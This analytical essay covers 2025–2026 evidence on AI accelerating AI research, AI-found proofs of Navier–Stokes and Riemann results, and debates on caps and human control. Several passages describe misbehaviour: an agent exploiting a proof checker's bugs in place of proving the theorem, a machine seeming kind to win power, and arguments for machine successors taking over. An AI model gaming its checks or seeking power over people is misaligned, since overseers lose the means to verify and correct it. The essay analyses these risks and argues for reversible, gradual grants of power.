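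The sharpest dispute is about computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 large test runs a month. If it replaces its staff with ten times as many artificial researchers, they may choose better experiments, but they still can't run more than 100 a month.

More efficient software does not automatically solve this. It makes both test runs and the company's largest models cheaper, so the company trains larger models. If a useful test has to grow in proportion to those models, the company can still afford only the same number of tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that in that case software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

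Tests may not have to grow that way, because researchers already predict how some methods will work at large scale from very small runs, and AI systems that do research might get better at such predictions. But some ideas show their value only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, helps much more at large scale than at small. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has the data to settle the question.

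### What the companies count

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of agent activity for every human working day.

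These figures show that AI has taken over a great deal of work, but they don't measure how much faster research goes. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, she can finish at most twice as many projects, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Her code output might rise much more than that, because she would also write programs that weren't worth the effort before. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that growth in code output overstates the gain in research for this kind of reason, though some of his colleagues disagree.

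Asking the researchers doesn't solve the problem. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had found that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, which METR defines by how long they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues report that this length used to double every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI could complete projects of several months by mid-2028. Ord warns against reading too much into this measure, because an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test, and another system might still solve much harder problems.

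### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

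METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

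METR also tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80 per cent applies to the extra speed, a company now working at twice its old pace would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

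Outsiders can't check this judgment because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later suggested in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that computing power for experiments was a likely driver of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training. If a company gives its researchers many more chips for experiments, they will find more improvements even if AI helps them no more than before.

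The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted well with a single jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump came with Anthropic's larger Mythos models. If this fit is right, growth still accelerated, but part of the apparent speed-up was a one-time gain.

Anthropic's figures point to a similar speed-up. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks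 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Test scores become less useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore proposed an older measure. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is

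−(1/N) Σ ln qᵢ,

where N is the number of pieces and qᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on code from its own collection that it had kept out of their training. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

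Automated research might cause a break like this, but so could ordinary events. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared near the break as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, human researchers had made steady progress that did not show up in OpenAI's models until the company solved its problems with large training runs. It then caught up quickly, helped by unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

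Catching up after a slow period would eventually end, so gw's explanation will look weaker if the loss keeps falling at the new rate after OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas.

Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

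Two capability indexes do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long output. A model can do well on a test by reasoning at length even if it is worse at predicting the next piece of text.

In December, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool" because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in Pachocki's suggestion that companies use loss to set common limits on their progress.

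Lorica reports two problems that Anthropic raised with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the waiting time to look for better ways to train models. A flat loss curve would therefore not prove that research had slowed.

### What AI researchers expected

The companies' staff know more about their own progress than outsiders do, but they may also be more inclined to believe in it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about automated AI research, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and nonprofits.

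Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated researchers, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and they often expected choosing to be harder. One student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models learn what is typical in their data. Another interviewee thought models could already generate plenty of ideas but could not identify the good ones. Computing power was the practical constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews, compared with five for data.

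Each group gave reasons to discount the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics said the companies have a motive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. One academic said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot" at a university, which suggests that some academics may have been more open to the idea than they admitted in public.

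The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on related subjects or knew earlier participants, and only one in seven agreed to take part. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that produces "exponential growth" in capabilities. AI efficiency already grows exponentially, so a participant could agree that such a process is possible without expecting the kind of acceleration in the growth model.

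### AI 2027 and events so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of the whole sequence, is a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon become superhuman. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Its five authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They later clarified that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

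If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance of AGI and spreads the rest over many other years, 2027 can be the most likely single year even though AGI will probably arrive in another year. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count against the scenario, but much less against the forecast behind it.

The early part of the scenario has held up well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that a twofold speed-up puts events several months ahead of the scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Most forecasters, including professionals with excellent records, had expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

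Tadepalli reports that AI 2027 has since updated its forecast using METR's findings. The new forecast gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027.

Success so far is weak evidence for that final step. Several very different futures would look much the same up to this point, including one in which AI becomes excellent at AI research and then stalls in other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone could accept every number METR published and still expect progress in medicine or management to stall for lack of data. Forecasters who underestimated recent progress were also mostly predicting scores on tests, where AI improves fastest.

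### How late anyone could tell

The growth model suggests that early data will not distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. Li and colleagues calculated how long even an ideal observer would have to wait to tell them apart. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies A by the same amount. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and how fast that rate would rise if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

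The table uses the central estimates from Chan and colleagues. The last column gives the expected time between her decision and the model's blow-up.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements she must see | Expected wait (months) | Expected time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If improvements are small and frequent, she gets many observations and can decide while most of the time remains. If progress comes in a few large steps, she has few observations until near the end. When improvements double A, she can't decide until progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start.

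Real observers are in a worse position because they see new models and test scores, not every useful idea, and don't know when any acceleration began or how strong it is. Li and colleagues prove that if an acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough to reliably rule it out. But people inside a company have evidence that the mathematical model leaves out, such as whether their AI systems have begun to choose good experiments without help.

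The randomness also limits planning. Suppose each improvement doubles A and a government needs twelve months to prepare. To have a 95 per cent chance of being ready before the blow-up, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The current estimate is 4.5 months, so if AI took over all research today and the model were right, a government that started now would have about an 86 per cent chance of being ready in time.

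Ord adds that even with better data, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that growth will reach infinity, because that depends on its whole future course. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would stay finite at every date, although many people who saw the first three figures would conclude that a blow-up was coming. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, since these show how much faster the loop could still become.

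### Acceleration before AGI

The measurements suggest that AI may speed up research before any machine reaches human-level generality, which reverses the order in the four-step claim. There is still no agreement that AGI exists, but METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The systems involved have uneven abilities. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system with such gaps can still save researchers a lot of time if they do the parts it can't.

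So far this is evidence that AI makes research faster, not that the acceleration can sustain itself. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research and then stops getting more helpful. Efficiency that used to grow sixfold a year would grow 36-fold a year, but the growth rate would then stay constant. An intelligence explosion would require the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to make up for the problems getting harder.

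Chan and colleagues judge that AI does not yet contribute enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. A company could test this more directly by holding one research team's staff and computing power constant while giving it each new model as it appeared. If the team's rate of progress kept rising from one model to the next, AI progress would be sustaining its own acceleration. If the rate rose once and then levelled off, AI would look more like a very good research tool.

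## AI results people struggle to follow, and proposals to stay in charge (2025 to 2026)

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics and computer science. In 1998, Vinge had accepted a mild form of his prediction, that people would understand superhuman progress less well than past advances. The solutions allow a first test of this prediction, but only a partial one, because the systems surpass people at some tasks and not at others. The clearest sign that Vinge was right would be a result that no group of people could explain, even with the machines' help.

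### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite at some moment. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

About 10,000 AI agents using an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The work took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If every agent worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

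The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been using AI to work on closely related problems, and they released their own results the same day. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their work, and OpenAI denies having seen their work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If Buckmaster is right, people had picked out the promising approach before the agents began.

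Buckmaster explained some of the main ideas over the phone to Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Tao (2026) describes the approach in a way that people who could not check any of the proof can follow. One starts with a flow and keeps adding small, rapid ripples in one place. The larger motion strengthens the ripples exponentially until they take over, just in time to strengthen the next, finer set in the same way. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time.

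Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that a solution produced mostly by AI might spoil the problem's main value to mathematicians, which was that work on it could prepare the next round of progress. He thought the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know how far they can trust their simulations of fluids.

So far the problem has remained productive. In November Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they wrote this proof for human readers, with heavy AI assistance. It will take longer to find out whether the field will keep producing ideas that people can use elsewhere.

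### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of x. There are about 51 million primes below one billion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by not much more than 32,000.

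Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He had steered the work towards two ideas that combined well in a simpler setting, and Claude then took it far beyond what he could follow. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, so he could not fully explain the proof.

He published it only as Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take 197 days. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

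By the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- All of Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library.
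- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

People have been slower to understand the proof. A group of readers published an outline of it in *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026). The proof first sets an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. It then shows that a counterexample on one side of a particular line would break this limit, and a symmetry rules out counterexamples on the other side. Most mathematicians could follow this summary, but nearly all the difficulty lies in the first step.

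Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It aims to give a proof in ordinary mathematical language, but relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation that leaves one essential estimate unproved. The Lean code proves what both accounts leave out, so the theorem is not in doubt, but in early December people had no complete version that they could read.

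The original proof was much longer than it needed to be. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, explains that volunteers had cut only about 8 per cent by automatically deleting unused code, so Sernau's group had to rewrite the argument.

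The enormous length of the first version was therefore poor evidence that people couldn't understand the ideas. Human mathematicians have also produced proofs that hardly anyone has read in full. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers. But somebody understood each part of that proof when it appeared, which was not true of Alpöge's proof.

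The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this difference is decisive. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people must be able to understand and share a proof, because only then can they see for themselves why the theorem is true. Mathematicians do want this, and the Lean code doesn't provide it, but "empty" goes too far. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming a general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so programmers can now rely on the test without reading any of the Lean code.

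Hardly anyone predicted the timing. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in October the problem was still out of AI's reach and suggested that people and AI might make progress on it together around 2050. Five weeks later, Alpöge and Claude had solved it. In March, Tao had also said that such a problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected fields. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to the exhaustive search Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. An expert's failure to predict a result is therefore weak evidence that people won't be able to explain it.

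### Two algorithms that people rewrote

Computer scientists had less trouble with two other results, because people rewrote them before publication.

The first result concerns two problems that researchers had long used as standards of difficulty. 3SUM asks for three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. For inputs of size n, the known methods took roughly n² and n³ steps, and many researchers assumed that these exponents could not be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved this by lowering them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that she and Josh Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

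The other is a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A telephone company might use one to decide where to lay cable between towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

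People who can simplify a proof and make it stronger must understand a good deal of it, so these two results count against Vinge's prediction more clearly than the Riemann proof supports it. They also show a division of labour that Hanson might have expected in 1998, in which people learn ideas they did not discover.

### Hard results, too many results and results of unknown importance

People can fail to follow AI research for different reasons, and only one of them is that the ideas are too hard.

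There is also too much to read. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in mathematics. If there were 300 and each took a specialist a month to understand, one person would need 25 years. A hundred specialists could finish in three months, but by then AI systems might have produced several hundred more. A computer can check all these proofs in Lean, but this doesn't show which ideas in them are worth learning.

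*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) gives a smaller example. Google's Cogentic, a team of AI agents, posted six papers in one day on subjects from number theory to game theory, and by late November no outside expert had worked through any of them. People tend to read results on well-known problems first, so a result on an obscure question might go unread for years. Independent mathematicians have already rewritten and extended one of OpenAI's October proofs, which concerned how much computation it takes to multiply large tables of numbers, an operation on which modern AI depends.

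Experts also forget papers they are able to understand. In a blog post of 25 November on that week's results, Aaronson discussed a paper in which Yupan Liu had used AI to settle a question about quantum computing. Aaronson thought it would have been one of the top results of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it within days because too much else was competing for his attention.

There may soon be fewer mathematicians to read AI's results. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, so the figure might be higher now. They were also describing their expectations soon after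 startling news, and many of them may stay. But if even a quarter of them left, mathematics would lose many of the people best placed to explain AI's results to others.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody may know yet whether a result matters. The new 3SUM method hardly saves any work in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, all else being equal. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

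The result could still matter a great deal in theory. Researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if 3SUM or shortest paths is hard. They had proved some of those problems equivalent to shortest paths, so the result immediately gives faster methods for them. For others, it only removes a reason to think that no faster method exists, and nobody knows how many of them AI or people will now be able to solve faster.

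In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares that proof to "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but the rest of the game showed how good it was. A Go game ends within hours and has a winner, so experts could soon judge the move, whereas it may take decades to find out what a theorem is good for.

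Being more intelligent would help people understand difficult ideas but would help much less with the other two problems. Even a brilliant reader has limited time and can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet. Vinge's prediction could therefore come true in practice even if people were able to understand each advance, because machines produced too many to keep up with.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

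Understanding an AI's result is easier than learning to think as it does. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess ideas from DeepMind's program AlphaZero.

The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn from examples of it. They also discarded patterns that human games already seemed to contain.

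Four leading grandmasters then worked through positions that illustrated these ideas, in three stages. They first chose their own moves, then studied similar positions together with AlphaZero's choices, and finally looked for good moves in new positions without help. Each stage had 12 or 16 positions, depending on the player. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

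The player who improved least got one more answer right out of 16, and the player who improved most got five more out of 12. With so few positions, luck could account for some of the improvement. No comparison group took the tests without the lesson, so practice may have helped too. Still, all four players improved, even though AlphaZero could not explain anything in words and they had only examples to learn from. This is some evidence for Hanson's view that people can learn concepts they would not have found for themselves.

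The experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had selected ideas that were easy to teach. If AlphaZero also used ideas that no weaker player could pick up, the researchers would have discarded them at the start.

The mathematical results had similar advantages. People had chosen the problems, so they knew what an answer would mean before they had one. The proofs used a library of definitions that people had written, and Claude helped to shorten its own argument. A vastly superhuman machine might work on its own questions, using concepts it had invented, and might have reasons to keep its methods secret. Even an honest explanation could run to millions of pages that nobody could shorten. The cases from 2026 are therefore good evidence about machines that are somewhat beyond people in a few fields, but much weaker evidence about vastly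 superhuman ones.

### Altman's limit on intelligence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed keeping AI within the range people can follow. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

Altman has been inconsistent about when the singularity begins. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that we were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity, but by December he was saying that it was about to begin. He may have used "singularity" in different senses, but the two later statements can't both be true of the same event.

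Altman said that as models become much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do or how soon. He thought governments would need to cap AI's intelligence relative to ours so that people could "still understand and make good predictions" about what was coming. He also wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because he was not very confident that unrestricted recursive self-improvement would end well for people. A week earlier, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), he and Greg Brockman had asked AI companies to agree on such limits among themselves, with new safeguards before each increase.

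It would be hard to tell when a machine had reached the limit, because AI's abilities are uneven. GPT-6 still fails at some debugging, while a related system solves problems that computer scientists had been unable to solve for decades. A regulator could limit each ability separately, but would then have to decide whether an AI that is already superhuman at mathematics must get worse at it.

A limit on intelligence would also not limit how much AI systems produce. A company could keep every model at the level of a good scientist and run ten million copies, and nobody could read everything they wrote. Altman's limit on speed would help more with this problem. A limit on intelligence would not necessarily make the future predictable either, since AI systems that have not reached general superintelligence have already surprised leading mathematicians.

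Altman does not think the limit has to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter. But the limit could become weaker than he intends if people count as smarter whenever they have better AI to help them. Each improvement in AI would then raise the human level, and so raise the level AI is allowed to reach.

### Whether control requires understanding

Altman justified the limit partly by saying that things we can't understand "may also be harder for us to control". This is probably true of many things, but understanding and control don't always go together.

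Understanding something is not enough to control it. Volcanologists know a lot about why volcanoes erupt, but they cannot stop an eruption. A government might likewise fully understand how a rival's AI works but have no way to switch it off. Even where people could act, they might be unable to agree. For example, each country might understand the danger of an AI race but keep racing because the others do.

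Full understanding is not always necessary, either. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They saw which plants gave more grain and decided which seeds to sow.

Nobody had to understand the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code to decide whether to accept it, because people could rely on much smaller programs to check it. Those programs can have faults, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a worry that an AI agent that was supposed to write a proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to, but AI had become very good at finding such bugs. His answer was a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, given the standard axioms of set theory.

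People kept control here because they had written down exactly what they wanted, had a reliable way to test whether they had got it, and could reject anything that failed. They still had to understand the statement and the test. If the library had contained the wrong hypothesis, every checker might have approved a proof of something other than what people wanted.

Most important decisions lack such a statement. A council could ask an AI system for a fair budget, but no file defines fairness, and the effects of a bad budget on a school may take ten years to appear. The council would have to follow the reasons for the budget or trust them. Altman's argument is therefore stronger for decisions about people's lives, where nobody can check the answer independently, than for mathematics, where AI is furthest ahead.

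Rejecting an AI's answer may also be difficult. If a city's power grid depends on a machine, its engineers can't simply refuse the machine's next instruction, even if they have every right to do so and understand exactly what is wrong, whereas a mathematician can ignore a distrusted proof without consequence.

### Who should decide

AI companies had argued about this in public two weeks before Altman's podcast. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Without naming Anthropic, Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic replied that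 it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

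His distinction works well for a single car. The passenger chooses the destination, can see whether the car is going there and can take a taxi next time. But if one program directs every car in a city, its routing determines which streets carry the heavy traffic, and so which children grow up beside it. A council would once have debated that choice. As more tasks like this pass to machines, people could give up much of their power without deciding to.

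There are good reasons to let AI make individual decisions. If doctors miss ten cancers in every thousand scans and a program misses two, a hospital that insists on human judgement will miss eight more per thousand. A hospital that uses the program could still give people a say by having them set its aims and review its record, and by keeping enough doctors who can read scans. That last precaution costs money every year and seems pointless until the program fails, so the hospital is likely to cut it first.

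Amodei and Altman disagree less than they appear to, since both say people should stay in charge. Their companies compete for customers and governments' trust, so each man has a reason to make the other's position sound extreme.

### The case for machine successors

Some people do think that machines should take over eventually, as Moravec did in the 1980s. One of the best known is Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that control will inevitably pass to digital minds or to augmented humans. His argument runs roughly like this:

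1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should go.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first three steps are plausible, though the first could change if governments agreed to a treaty. The fourth needs more support. The cleverest people seldom run countries, because power also depends on numbers, money and the loyalty of others. Machines might gain those too, since software is easy to copy and can earn money, but they would gain them sooner in a society that let them own property. "Over time" also leaves open whether succession would take twenty years or two thousand, which matters to anyone alive now.

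Even if succession is inevitable, it might not be good. Sutton says people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. But parents are proud of particular children for what they are like. Choosing to see the machines as offspring doesn't settle whether pride would make sense, because that depends on what the machines do and whether they have any experiences.

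The writer Daniel Faggella describes a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future in place of humanity. The strongest reason for letting it do so is that human lives may not be the best lives possible. If machines could have richer experiences than ours and far outnumber us, keeping the future for humans might prevent an enormous amount of good.

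That reason supports creating such minds more directly than it supports giving them power over us. People value the lives of children and animals without letting either govern. A worthy successor might also be willing to share, so humans could keep running their own affairs while it used the rest of the solar system. Faggella's argument would justify a full transfer of power only if human rule left the new minds much worse off, or if they would govern people better than people do.

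People would also have to recognise a worthy successor. A machine that wanted power would have good reason to appear wise and kind, and no accepted test shows whether a machine is conscious. Roden's problem of judging posthumans becomes practical here, because people would have to judge the machines before giving up the means to correct a mistake. They could first grant the machines small, reversible powers and watch the results for many years. Someone confident that the machines were worthy would lose little by waiting, unless a rival was about to hand power to worse ones.
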